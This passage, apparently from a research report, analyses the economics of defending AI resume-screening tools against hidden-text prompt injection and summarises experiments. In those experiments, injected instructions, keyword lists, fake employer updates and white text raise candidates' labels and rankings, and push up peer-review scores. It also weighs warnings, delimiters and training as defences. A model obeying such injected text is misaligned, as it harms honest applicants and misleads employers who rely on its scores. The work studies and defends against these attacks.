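| Best spend | about $2,160 | $9,000 |
| Probability of success after that spend | about 6.3% | 2% |
| Expected loss that remains | about $3,160 | $10,000 |

In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with Lucyshyn and Zhou, extended the model to losses that fall outside the firm. In the example, a buyer that considers only its own losses would spend about $2,160. Spending another $6,840 would reduce combined expected losses by about $21,600, but most of that benefit would go to other people. A buyer that spent the full $9,000 would still expect to lose $1,000 of its own, for a total cost of $10,000, the same as its expected loss with no protection.

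Even so, a self-interested buyer reduces the probability of a successful attack from 20% to 6.3%, about three quarters of the reduction that would be best for everyone. Misaligned incentives alone should therefore produce weak protection more often than none, at least where the buyer knows its own risk. A tool with no defence at all needs another explanation, such as a buyer unaware of the danger or a defence that is expensive to set up.

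The second family of formulas suggests another reason for doing nothing. When a system is almost certain to fail, modest spending barely helps, so the firm may do better to spend its money elsewhere. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, Gordon and Loeb found that the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. A vendor might reason this way about prompt injection in general, but not about hidden text, which hireEZ already detects.

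### When few people attack

The example assumed that someone would attack. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines why so many careless internet users come to no harm. In one survey it cites, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet fewer than 5% of users are estimated to have an account hijacked each year.

Their answer is that criminals who attack in bulk need to make a profit on average. Slightly simplified, an attack pays only if

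(1 − P) × Σ pᵢGᵢ > C

where P is the probability that a bank or other service stops the fraud, pᵢ is the probability that the attack works on user i, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, and C is the cost of attacking everyone. Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their banking password. For 1% of people a program can find the dog's name online, and for 1% it can find the bank username. Florêncio and Herley point out that the attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked, and has to share it with any other criminal who has had the same idea. The few people with this bad password are safe because there are too few of them to be worth finding. They can reasonably leave it as it is, even though an attacker who singled one of them out might succeed.

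Florêncio and Herley's analysis excludes attackers who target one particular person or aren't motivated by money, and it doesn't fit applicants well either. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they reach from those that take effort for each victim. Hidden text in a resume is the first kind, since the applicant writes it once and can send the same file to fifty employers. But the applicant doesn't have to search a million accounts for a valuable one, because they want every job they apply for.

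For a single applicant, the condition for profit becomes something like

s × G > c + d × K

where s is the probability that the text turns a rejection into an interview, G is the value of that interview, c is the cost of adding the text, d is the probability of getting caught, and K is what the applicant loses if caught. If the employer has no defence and nobody reads the file closely, d is close to zero and c is a few minutes' work. If the text raised the chance of an interview by just one percentage point at each of fifty employers, the applicant could expect half an extra interview. The expense that protects careless internet users does not protect a screening tool.

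Attacks might still be rare for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in only about 1% of hireEZ's resumes. Many applicants are honest, and others may not know the trick, doubt that it works or fear exposure. If the probability of an attack in the Gordon–Loeb example falls from certainty to 1%, the buyer's L falls from $50,000 to $500. With these values of v and α, extra security is worth buying only when L is above $5,000. Even the combined loss of $500,000 gives an L of exactly $5,000, so the best spend is zero even if outsiders' losses are counted. Better incentives would then not change the decision to leave the tool unprotected.

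However, 1% of resumes is not 1% of job openings. If 200 people apply for a post and each independently has a 1% chance of having hidden text in their resume, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

For a post with a dozen applicants it is about 11%. Most of these attempts won't change who gets the job, so the chance of harm is lower in both cases. But a large employer with hundreds of applicants per post can't justify a lack of protection on the grounds that few resumes contain injections. That argument is stronger for a small firm that reads every application anyway.

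The probability of an attack can also change. Gordon and Loeb treat it as fixed, reasoning that firms usually have more control over their weaknesses than over their attackers. But applicants talk to each other and read advice online, so if hidden text works on unprotected tools, more of them will probably try it. A vendor's decision to leave its tool unprotected may have been sensible when attacks were rare, but it can become a mistake even if the vendor changes nothing.

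### Fixed costs in small markets

In the example, the buyer could pay for protection a dollar at a time, but real defences have a fixed cost because someone has to design a detector, test it and connect it to the tool before it catches anything. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their 37% limit depends on there being no fixed cost, and that a firm should invest nothing if the fixed cost is high enough.

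In the example, the buyer's best level of security spending leaves it about $4,680 better off than having no protection, after allowing for that spending and the remaining risk. If the defence costs more than that to set up, the buyer will go without it. Counting everyone's losses, the gain is $81,000, so a defence that costs $30,000 to set up would be well worth having, but this buyer would not pay for it alone.

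Usually the vendor builds the defence and spreads the cost over its customers. Anderson notes that the first copy of software may cost millions while later copies cost very little. Suppose a detector costs $300,000 to build and every buyer is like the one in the example. The vendor needs 65 buyers to recover its money, even if it can charge each of them the full benefit. If the losses of displaced applicants counted too, four buyers would be enough to justify the detector. A vendor with 30 customers would therefore not build it, although, counting applicants' losses, it would be worth far more than it cost. For a vendor with 1,000 customers, the detector would cost only $300 per customer.

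This makes tools in the long tail, such as one for a single university's admissions or a few specialist journals, more likely to lack protection than a widely used resume screener, even if all the buyers are equally careful. hireEZ, which handles many resumes and has a detector, fits the pattern, though a single vendor can't confirm it. In the example, the detector wouldn't be worth its cost for a vendor with only two or three customers, even if the buyers bore every loss themselves. The remedy is to share the cost. Model providers already do this when they train a model against injection, and vendors could also share a detector for hidden text.

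Vendors may also put off security to get to market first. Anderson sums up this attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it rational where early customers are likely to stay. An employer that has built its recruitment around one system may well find it hard to leave. But makers of code tools also compete to be first, and they have still invested in security. Their customers suffer many of the failures themselves, which fits Anderson's argument about incentives. They also have far more customers to spread the cost over, so comparing code tools with screening tools can't show whether incentives or customer numbers matter more.

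The calculation for the detector also assumed that a vendor can charge buyers what protection is worth to them. Buyers will pay that much only if they can tell that the tool is protected. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, published by the Bank of Canada in 2024, models firms whose security spending clients cannot observe. In the model, firms spend too little on security even though they can try to signal their investment to attract clients.

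## Theory: why buyers cannot tell a protected tool from an unprotected one

An employer comparing two screening tools can see their prices, their features and a demonstration, but usually cannot tell whether either tool checks resumes for hidden text. The economist George Akerlof won a Nobel prize for analyzing how this kind of ignorance affects a market, with used cars as his example.

### From used cars to screening tools

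Anderson and Moore illustrate the argument with a used-car market. A town has 100 used cars for sale, 50 good ones worth $2,000 each and 50 "lemons" worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which are which, but the buyers don't. The average car is worth $1,500, so that looks like a fair price, but nobody with a good car will sell it for that. The good cars leave the market, buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price falls close to $1,000. Economists call this a market for lemons. Anderson and Moore expect the same in security software, because a user who can't tell good antivirus software from bad has little reason to pay $20 rather than $10.

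Here is a parallel example with invented figures. An employer values a year's use of an unprotected screening tool at $10,000 and a protected one at $13,000, because protection would save it $3,000 in wasted interviews and poor hires. The unprotected tool costs its vendor $9,500 per customer to supply, and the protected one costs $12,000. If employers could tell the tools apart, the protected one would sell for between $12,000 and $13,000. It would also be better for the market as a whole, because it is worth $1,000 more than it costs to supply, while the unprotected tool is worth only $500 more.

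If employers can't tell protected tools from unprotected ones and believe that half of all tools are protected, they will pay at most $11,500 for either kind. The vendor of the protected tool would lose $500 on every customer, so it will drop the protection or stop selling. Employers who realise this will then pay no more than $10,000.

Employers would pay enough to cover the cost of protection if they believed that at least two thirds of tools had it, since $10,000 + ⅔ × $3,000 = $12,000. But that belief would not stay true for long, because any vendor could leave the protection out, charge the same price and keep an extra $2,500 per customer. A used car is already good or bad when its owner decides to sell it, whereas a vendor chooses how good to make its software. A high price doesn't prove that a tool is protected, because a vendor can charge the same for an unprotected one.

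Even if every buyer could see which tools were protected, the $3,000 would still leave out the harm to displaced applicants.

### How well the argument fits

The lemons argument requires quality to vary between products. It probably does, since hireEZ has two detectors and the underlying models differ in how well they resist injection, but nobody has published a count of tools with no defence. Buyers also have to want protection. An employer that has never heard of hidden text chooses on price and features. More publicity about hidden text might change its mind, whereas in a market for lemons buyers already want the better product but can't identify it.

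The lemons problem also requires better quality to cost more to supply. Apart from the time people spend checking the resumes it flags, a detector's main cost is in building it. A vendor that already has one will probably keep it running even if its tool sells at the ordinary price, whereas the owner of a good car can keep it rather than sell it for the price of an average one. The problem should therefore show up mainly as detectors that vendors never build or don't keep up to date.

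The theory fits least well where it assumes that buyers can't check. During a trial, an employer could add white text to copies of twenty old resumes, submit both versions and compare the scores. If the altered copies consistently scored higher, the tool would have a problem. This test would take a few hours and expose a tool with no protection, but a good result would prove less, because applicants may know tricks that the employer didn't try.

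Employers may have a sensible reason not to test the tools themselves. If a test takes $1,000 of staff time and an employer is considering four tools, testing them all costs $4,000, which is more than the $3,000 that protection is worth to it. Every other employer faces the same calculation, although one set of results would serve them all. A trade association could run the tests once and publish the results. A private tester would find it harder to make money by selling them, because one customer could pass them on to the rest.

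### When the vendor does not know either

When neither the buyer nor the vendor knows how secure the software is, Anderson and Moore call the situation "even worse than a lemons market". Buyers then have no reason to pay more for protection, and vendors have little reason to invest in it.

Many screening vendors probably don't know how well their own tools are protected. A vendor knows whether it has built a detector, but it can't count the injected resumes that the detector misses. A vendor that relies on the model's own resistance to injection may know even less, because the model provider can release a new version that behaves differently.

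Honest vendors can't solve this problem by disclosing more, because someone first has to produce the information. Anderson and Moore discuss markets in which people sell newly discovered software flaws, so that the price shows how hard the flaws are to find. A bug bounty for a screening tool could provide similar evidence. If a vendor offered $5,000 and nobody collected it for a year despite many attempts, buyers could reasonably conclude that the tool was harder to fool than one whose vendor paid out in the first week. Anderson and Moore also describe Rainer Böhme's proposal for tradable contracts, some of which pay out if nobody finds a flaw by a set date and others if somebody does. Their prices would show how secure investors thought the software was, but a specialised screening tool is unlikely to attract enough investors.

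Insurance could also help, since insurers can send experts to assess a firm and gradually learn to price its risks. But insurers dislike losses that hit many customers at once, and one successful trick could affect every screening tool built on the same model. A more basic obstacle is that an employer can't claim for a bad hire if it doesn't know that hidden text was responsible, so insurers would have few claims to learn from.

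### Why experience does not teach the buyer

The buyer of a used car will probably discover a bad gearbox within weeks, but an employer with an unprotected screening tool sees an ordinary list of candidates with scores and reasons. Those reasons may include skills that a candidate inserted through hidden text. If that candidate interviews badly, the employer can't conclude that hidden text raised the score, because some honest candidates with high scores also interview badly. If the candidate does well and gets the job, the employer has no reason to complain.

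The employer can't measure how much the injection hurt its hiring because it never learns how well the candidates it rejected would have done. If it interviews the top ten and another applicant's hidden text pushes an honest applicant from tenth place to eleventh, she goes to work for someone else, and her performance there doesn't appear in the employer's records.

An employer could in principle detect the lack of protection statistically, but only with a great deal of data. For example, if 30% of the people it interviewed were unsuitable when it used a protected tool, and 33% when it used an unprotected one, it would need records of about 3,760 interviews for each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At ten interviews per job, that means 376 jobs with each tool, and the jobs and applicants would have to be similar. Few employers hire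 on that scale, and fewer would run two tools side by side to compare them.

A vendor with a working detector can show customers the injections it has caught. A recruiter who sees an applicant's hidden white-text list of skills displayed in black will understand what the detector is for. But she won't see the injections it missed, so she can't tell from the display whether it catches nearly all of them or only the crudest.

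### Seals on websites

When buyers can't judge quality, an outside organisation can judge it for them and award a seal. The seal is useful only if good products are more likely to get it than bad ones. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether this was true of the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors.

Among about half a million of the web's most popular sites, Edelman compared those that held a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, to those that didn't. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software entered a different email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

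Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less after seeing the seal. The result held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail the tests.

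TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' reports about themselves and charged the sites it approved up to $7,999 a year. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. Its membership also seems to have got worse. If sites' later behaviour is a fair guide to their earlier behaviour, none of its 28 members was untrustworthy in January 1998, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were in January 2006. Edelman suggests that a certifier can build a reputation on good early members and then keep selling certificates to worse ones, because some users are slow to notice and others never do.

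TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings. It said 12% of applicants failed and every successful applicant had to make changes before getting the seal. It also objected to the use of SiteAdvisor as a benchmark, arguing that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and was sometimes too harsh. Of the four bad sites Edelman had named, it said two had left the programme and one had never been a member but was on the list by mistake, while the fourth was still certified.

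TRUSTe's objection to Edelman's measure had some merit, because its seal covered how a site handled personal information, and a site could follow those rules while sending hundreds of emails a week. But Edelman had chosen that measure because visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. An employer could similarly misread a screening vendor's security certificate by assuming that it also covers the tool's scores.

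BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal did better. It required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, a satisfactory record on complaints and compliance with about three dozen rules. Only 3 of the 287 sites in the sample with this seal were untrustworthy (1.0%), though with so few cases the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. The scheme was slow and small, with 631 certificates, and it later closed to new applicants. Slow, individual checks might be more practical for screening vendors because there are far fewer of them than commercial websites, but fewer vendors would also share the cost of running the scheme.

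### Security reports, questionnaires and bias audits

Software companies often show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the controls that protect customer data. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* says these reports can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An examiner might consider hidden text under processing integrity, but none of the five subjects requires testing whether it changes a resume's score.

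The article also describes pressure on accountants to produce cheap, fast reports, some of which differ only in the client's name and logo. In 2026, anonymous former customers accused Delve, a company that helps others obtain these reports, of fabricating them. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they alleged that 493 of the 494 reports they examined were nearly identical. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the accountants' professional body planned closer monitoring, starting in June, of firms that do SOC 2 work. The Common Criteria, an older government-backed scheme for evaluating security products, had a similar weakness. Vendors paid for their own evaluations and, Anderson and Moore write, shopped around for the easiest evaluator.

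Some newer schemes do cover prompt injection. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes it in its AI Controls Matrix, a list of 247 security objectives for AI systems. Companies can answer a related questionnaire, which has 320 questions according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026), and publish the result in a public registry. At the basic level, companies assess themselves. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) names Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk as early participants, and none of them specializes in hiring software. Screening vendors could use the scheme, but a buyer would still have to ask whether the answers covered injected commands, hidden lists of skills or both.

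Universities have their own questionnaire for vendors, HECVAT. Version 4 has 321 questions, 32 of them on AI, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025). The question closest to the problem of hidden text is about ways of detecting "anomalous or harmful inputs". A vendor could truthfully answer yes because it blocks abusive messages, even if it had never checked a personal statement for white text. Other questions cover what the model may do. One of them, which carries the maximum weight of ten, is about whether the model starts with minimal access to data and other systems, according to HECVAT Pro's *Default AI Permission Restrictions*. Such limits protect student records but don't stop hidden text from changing an applicant's score.

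Vendors fill in HECVAT themselves. Socrative, which makes classroom software, publishes an overall score of 89%. Craciun's *Vendor Assessment (HECVAT)* explains that the workbook calculated this score from the company's own responses. Such answers help a buyer only if the vendor would lose something by giving a false one, and they can't help much when the vendor doesn't know the truth.

New York City goes further and lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the minimum calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out the share selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest one. For a tool that gives scores,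 the auditor does the same with the share of each group scoring above the median. The rule does not require a test for prompt injection.

Such an audit can miss injection completely. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 40 of each, so the ratio is 1.00. Now suppose five men and five women use hidden text to displace five honest men and five honest women. The tool still selects 40 of each and the ratio is still 1.00, although an eighth of the places have gone to the wrong people. If one sex used hidden text more than the other, the ratio would change, but the auditor would not see why.

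Under the city's system, several employers can rely on the same audit if they contribute their data. Employers could share the cost of an injection test in the same way, but it is unclear whether anyone would enforce a testing requirement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the State Comptroller found the city's enforcement of the existing law "ineffective".

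### Products sold as protection

A vendor that doesn't want to build its own defence can buy a guardrail, usually a separate model that classifies the main model's inputs and outputs as harmful or harmless. But the vendor then can't tell whether the guardrail works, just as its customers can't tell whether its tool is protected. Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that most of these products don't work and that the way companies sell them hides this.

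Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. He describes, in an account he calls somewhat speculative, how security companies sell guardrails. A company first attacks the customer's model with automated tools. The attack succeeds, as it would against any current model, and the alarmed customer buys a guardrail, although the attack gives no evidence that the guardrail works. Companies then support their claims by testing the guardrail on a fixed set of old attacks written to fool other models. When Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic let attackers adapt to the defences, the attacks succeeded far more often than the developers had reported. Schulhoff is even more dismissive of warnings written into the prompt, which a screening vendor could add in a minute and advertise as protection.

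Schulhoff sells courses and security testing, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. He has also admitted that the same essay misdescribed a different defence, CaMeL. He goes too far when he says that injection is no concern in 99% of cases. He reasons that a model without access to private data or other software can do little damage, but a screening tool without that access can still deny someone an interview.

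No guardrail company appears to have answered him directly. The closest reply is *AI Guardrails Are Useless* by Pelaseyed, who co-founded a guardrail company himself. He agrees that most guardrails are "security theater" but blames generic, static designs rather than the idea of guardrails. Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails* is more moderate and recommends that companies combine guardrails with other defences and that researchers test them in real applications against motivated attackers. For a screening vendor, such a test would have to use resumes, on which general-purpose detectors have done poorly.

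### Evidence of a lemons market

There seems to be no direct evidence of a lemons market in screening tools. Such evidence would have to show that buyers want protection but won't pay for it because they can't recognise it, and that vendors leave it out as a result. Nobody seems to have compared the prices of protected and unprotected tools, or asked employers what they believe they are buying. The silence of most vendors fits the theory, but they would be just as silent if employers had never thought about hidden text. hireEZ is a partial counterexample, since it built detectors and helped researchers publish an account of them, even though it had no independent seal to show that they work.

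An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could offer employers two similar tools, the more expensive of which advertises protection against prompt injection. They would tell some employers only about the risk and give others independent test results as well. If the warning alone led employers to choose the tool that advertised protection, ignorance of the risk would be the main obstacle. If employers paid more only after seeing the test results, the obstacle would be the one Akerlof described, that buyers cannot judge quality for themselves.

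## Laboratory experiments on hiring, reviewing and admissions tools

Employers rarely have test results for the screening tool they are buying, but researchers have tested the language models that such tools run on. They had a model rate a document, added some text to it, and had the model rate it again. The added text often raised the rating, though much more on some models than on others. Some defences would reject many honest applicants for every cheat they stopped.

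### One resume at a time

Mu and colleagues collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings in 14 fields. A program matched each profile to the most similar jobs, roughly as a job seeker might, and the researchers drew 150 of these pairs at random. They tested nine models, three of them at two settings. An attack counted as a success if it raised the candidate's label, for example from "not a match" to "potential match".

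The researchers injected four kinds of text: a single sentence telling the model that the candidate strongly matched the job, a list of keywords from the job description, an invented job that used those skills, and a fake update from the employer. The fake update, which they call job manipulation, said that the post was now entry-level, that experience was no longer necessary and that every applicant should count as a strong match. The researchers tried each text in four places: the beginning of the "About" section, the end of that section, fields such as the candidate's name or location, and the end of the resume.

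Averaged over these 16 combinations, attacks succeeded most often (95%) against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini at its minimal reasoning setting, and least often (21%) against the same model at its high setting, which lets it work through the problem before answering. The vendor chooses the setting and may save money by choosing minimal reasoning, because more reasoning usually costs more per resume. The buyer would notice that the tool was fast, but not that it was more vulnerable.

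More reasoning doesn't always help. On GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, it lowered the attack success rate only from 30% to 29%. Newer models aren't always safer either. Attacks succeeded 91% of the time against the full GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, compared with 39% against the older GPT-4o mini.

Job manipulation worked best in nine of the twelve combinations of model and setting, and keywords worked worst in ten. On GPT-4o mini, job manipulation succeeded 97.5% of the time and keywords 6.6%. Most of the injected text that Zhang and colleagues found in real resumes contained no explicit instruction, so applicants may mostly use the weaker methods, although invented experience did much better than keywords on most models.

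The comparison between kinds of text is not quite fair. The job manipulation text had about a dozen statements, many repeating the same point, while the instruction was one sentence, so the job manipulation text may owe some of its advantage to length. The keywords and invented jobs were also wrapped in web formatting, with labels such as "HIDDEN_SKILLS" that a real applicant would leave out and that could have made the text easier to detect.

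Chance may explain part of the lower success rates, such as the 6.6%, but it could hardly explain the 97.5%. A model can give the same resume a different label on a second run, and Mu and colleagues counted any rise in the label as a success without reporting how often the labels of unaltered resumes rose.

The most effective place in a resume to put an injection varied by model. Injections in fields such as name and location had the highest success rate in six of the twelve combinations, and those at the end of the resume did in four. A vendor that scanned only one part of the file would therefore leave applicants many other places to insert instructions.

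### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Mu and colleagues tested whether injected text promotes people who are plainly unsuitable. They asked three people with experience of software hiring to label 61 pairs of jobs and candidates. All three chose the same label for only 20 pairs, and for 19 of those the label was "not a match". The models gave these 19 candidates a better label 5.3% of the time without an attack and 42.2% of the time with injected text.

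This is the study's clearest evidence that hidden text can mislead a model about a candidate's suitability, because no annotator thought these candidates belonged in the pool. But it comes from only 19 pairs. The study tested many models and attacks on the same 19 people, so it is better evidence about the models than about how other candidates would fare.

Low agreement was a problem for the models too. When three of them labelled 463 pairs without any injected text, all three gave the same label to only 96, or 20.7%. Researchers often measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

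κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement they would expect by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.079 for the models and 0.122 for the people.

An honest applicant's chances depend heavily on which model the vendor chose. A version of DeepSeek R1 labelled 80.3% of the candidates a potential or strong match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave those labels to 19.9% of the same candidates. That gap is larger than the average effect of injected text on most of the models in the study.

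The order of the resumes can also matter. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave newer models two resumes to compare. When the stronger resume came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time.

### What a defence costs honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tested two defences on a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The model was apparently Qwen3 8B, since the share of candidates it accepted matches that model's. One defence was the prompt rule to reject cheats, and the other was the training to recognise stray instructions, which used 10,000 general conversations. To measure side effects, the researchers also ran the defended models on resumes with no injected text.

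| Defence | Attack success rate | Resumes without injected text that got a match label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Rule in the prompt | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Training | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

The rule cut attack success by 10.1 percentage points, the training by 15.4 and the combination by 26.3. The researchers report that false rejections rose by 12.5, 10.4 and 19.4 points, in the same order. These increases understate the effect on people who would otherwise have passed. Under the combination, match labels fell from 46.2% to 26.8%, so about 42% of them disappeared.

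Suppose 1,000 people apply through a tool that uses this model, and 1% of them inject text, about the share that Zhang and colleagues found. With both defences in place, two or three fewer of the ten injectors would succeed, but about 192 of the 990 other applicants would lose a match label. That is more than 70 honest applicants losing a label for each attack stopped, compared with about 67 for training alone and about 120 for the rule alone. About 42% of all applicants would have to inject text for the combined defence to stop as many attacks as the number of honest applicants who lose a label.

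Mu and colleagues calculated that training alone reduced the pool of qualified candidates by an average of 0.3 per job. An employer with several good candidates may hardly notice the loss. But an applicant who misses an interview because of the defence loses the whole opportunity, so the defence creates an externality of its own.

The experiment cannot show that the "false rejections" were wrong, because the researchers compared the model's labels with its own earlier labels, not with a reliable judgement of who was qualified. Some of the people who lost a label may not have deserved one. Even with both defences, the model accepted a larger share of candidates than Gemini did with none. An employer with a fixed number of interviews might also relax its criteria, in which case the defence would change which honest applicants got through rather than how many.

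The defences also differed in what they stopped. The rule roughly halved the success rate of invented experience, from 41.1% to 21.0%, but had almost no effect on job manipulation, which went from 80.9% to 80.7%. Training lowered the success rate of job manipulation to 54.6%, but that of keywords fell only from 16.3% to 12.3%. The small effect on keywords fits the training method, because a list of skills contains no request for the model to recognise.

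### Ten resumes in one ranking

Baxi and colleagues studied how injected text affects a ranking. They wrote synthetic resumes for an IT support job that required five years' experience. In one pool, all ten candidates had exactly five years. In another, five had five years and five had ten. The researchers added a sentence to one resume and compared its rank with and without the sentence. They repeated this for 100 rounds, shuffling the resumes each time.

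The researchers tested two sentences, one that only praised the candidate as exceptionally well qualified and one that ordered the model to classify the candidate as superior to all other applicants, whatever the resume contained. The table gives the average number of places the candidate gained and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which the candidate rose at all.

| Added sentence and candidate | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
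|---|---|---|
| Praise, all candidates equal | 4.2 (86%) | 0.6 (7%) |
| Order, all candidates equal | 4.1 (85%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Praise, less experienced candidate | 3.0 (41%) | −0.04 (7%) |
| Order, less experienced candidate | 6.5 (93%) | 2.6 (46%) |
| Praise, more experienced candidate | 1.5 (59%) | 0.1 (14%) |
| Order, more experienced candidate | 2.0 (79%) | 1.0 (49%) |

A gain of 4.2 places is close to the maximum. Ten equal candidates have an average place of 5.5, so one who always finished first would gain 4.5 on average. In the mixed pool, if the model normally ranks the five more experienced candidates above the other five, the two groups start in third and eighth place on average. The more experienced candidates can then gain at most two places on average, and the others at most seven. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the injected instruction came close to both limits, so it moved almost anyone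 who used it to the top or near it.

GPT-4o-mini's average of 0.6 places for praise is also misleading, because the sentence usually did nothing but occasionally moved a candidate from near the bottom to near the top. The resume rose in only 7.4% of rounds, so those rises must have averaged more than eight places.

### The places that rivals lose

In a strict ranking, the other nine candidates must together lose the 4.2 places the injector gains, an average of just under half a place each, though Baxi and colleagues did not measure this effect.

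Losing half a place matters because a candidate either gets an interview or doesn't. Suppose ten equal candidates compete for three interviews, so each has a 30% chance. If one injects text and always makes the top three, the other nine compete for two interviews, and each has a 22.2% chance. Each loses 7.8 percentage points, and together they lose the 70 points that the injector gains. When the injection changes who gets an interview, one rival loses theirs and the rest lose nothing.

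Injecting text helped candidates less as more of them did it. On DeepSeek-V3.2, few injectors still rose in the ranking once about eight of the ten resumes contained the text. When all ten contain it, the average gain must be zero, because one candidate can rise only if another falls.

This doesn't mean that the harm to honest candidates shrinks at the same rate. If k of the ten candidates inject text and gain g places each on average, each of the others loses

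k × g/(10 − k)

places on average. One injector who gains 4.2 places costs each rival less than half a place. If five injectors gained only two places each, every remaining honest candidate would lose two places. Honest candidates can therefore lose more as the trick spreads, even while it is becoming less useful to those who use it. Their losses disappear only when the injectors' total gain does.

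Roughly 1% of applicants inject text, so a pool of ten that contains any injectors is by far most likely to contain only one. An injector also gains the most when no one else in the pool injects text.

Baxi and colleagues do not make the connection, but their results give some support to the theoretical argument about externalities. Injection works very well among equal candidates, at least on DeepSeek-V3.2, and the employer loses least when candidates are equal. It may have hired someone dishonest, but otherwise the harm falls almost entirely on the rival candidates.

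The inference does not hold for every kind of text. On DeepSeek-V3.2, praise lifted an equal candidate in 86% of rounds but a less experienced one in only 41%, so it worked most reliably where the employer had little to lose. The command worked even better for less experienced candidates, and an employer that hires one of them over someone with twice the experience may well lose too. Employers should therefore have more reason to stop commands than praise.

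The effects may differ in size in real hiring. The experiment covered one job, two models that now have successors, and pools of ten candidates, with years of experience as the measure of quality. In a larger and more varied pool, fewer candidates would be so evenly matched.

### Newer models, and ways to mark off the resume

In November 2026 Roy and colleagues reported testing hidden commands on four newer downloadable models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The text they injected claimed that a manager had already selected the candidate, that someone had waived the missing requirements, or that the screener should accept related experience for now and check it later. Without protection, three of the four models often complied.

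The researchers then tried several ways of separating the resume from the tool's instructions. The simplest was a warning that the resume is evidence and never a source of instructions. They also combined this warning with markers at the start and end of the resume, with a special character in place of every space, or with an encoding the model had to decode before reading. Separation cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but not for every combination of model and method. With the warning alone, no attack succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B. Nemotron-3-Ultra still complied when the special character replaced the spaces.

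Mu and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B. With the model set to low reasoning, the rule against cheats reduced the success rate of job manipulation only from 74.1% to 65.9%. The two teams used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable. One team's warning told the model to punish a suspected cheat, while the other's told it to disregard any instruction and assess the candidate as usual. The second warning should do less harm if the model wrongly suspects an honest applicant.

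Replacing every space or encoding the whole resume might make real qualifications harder for the model to read. Roy and colleagues did not test whether it does, but they name testing both effects together as an immediate priority. They also tested only instructions, not hidden lists of skills.

The researchers also checked the models' stated reasons in attacks by applicants and by the employer's own staff. In all 93 cases in which an attack reversed the decision, the justification contained new errors or contradictions. In one example, the model changed its finding on the requirements from "not met" to "met" and gave a matching explanation. These results cast doubt on a common form of human review, because a recruiter who reads only the tool's reasons may find them convincing.

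*ResumeShield* (2026) describes a defence that a vendor can add without retraining the model or having access to its internals. It strips hidden structure from the file, normalises unusual character encodings, neutralises instructions and marks off what remains as data. None of these hiring experiments covers Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Hidden text in scientific papers

*Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented test of peer review. The researchers added tiny white text to the bottom of the last page of 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The wording came from real manuscripts in which authors had hidden such text. Five models then rated each paper from 1 to 10, with three independent reviews per paper.

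The researchers tried four fixed texts. They also had a model rewrite the text up to three times in response to the reviews it produced. The table gives average ratings.

| Reviewing model | No hidden text | Most effective fixed text | Most effective rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
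| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |

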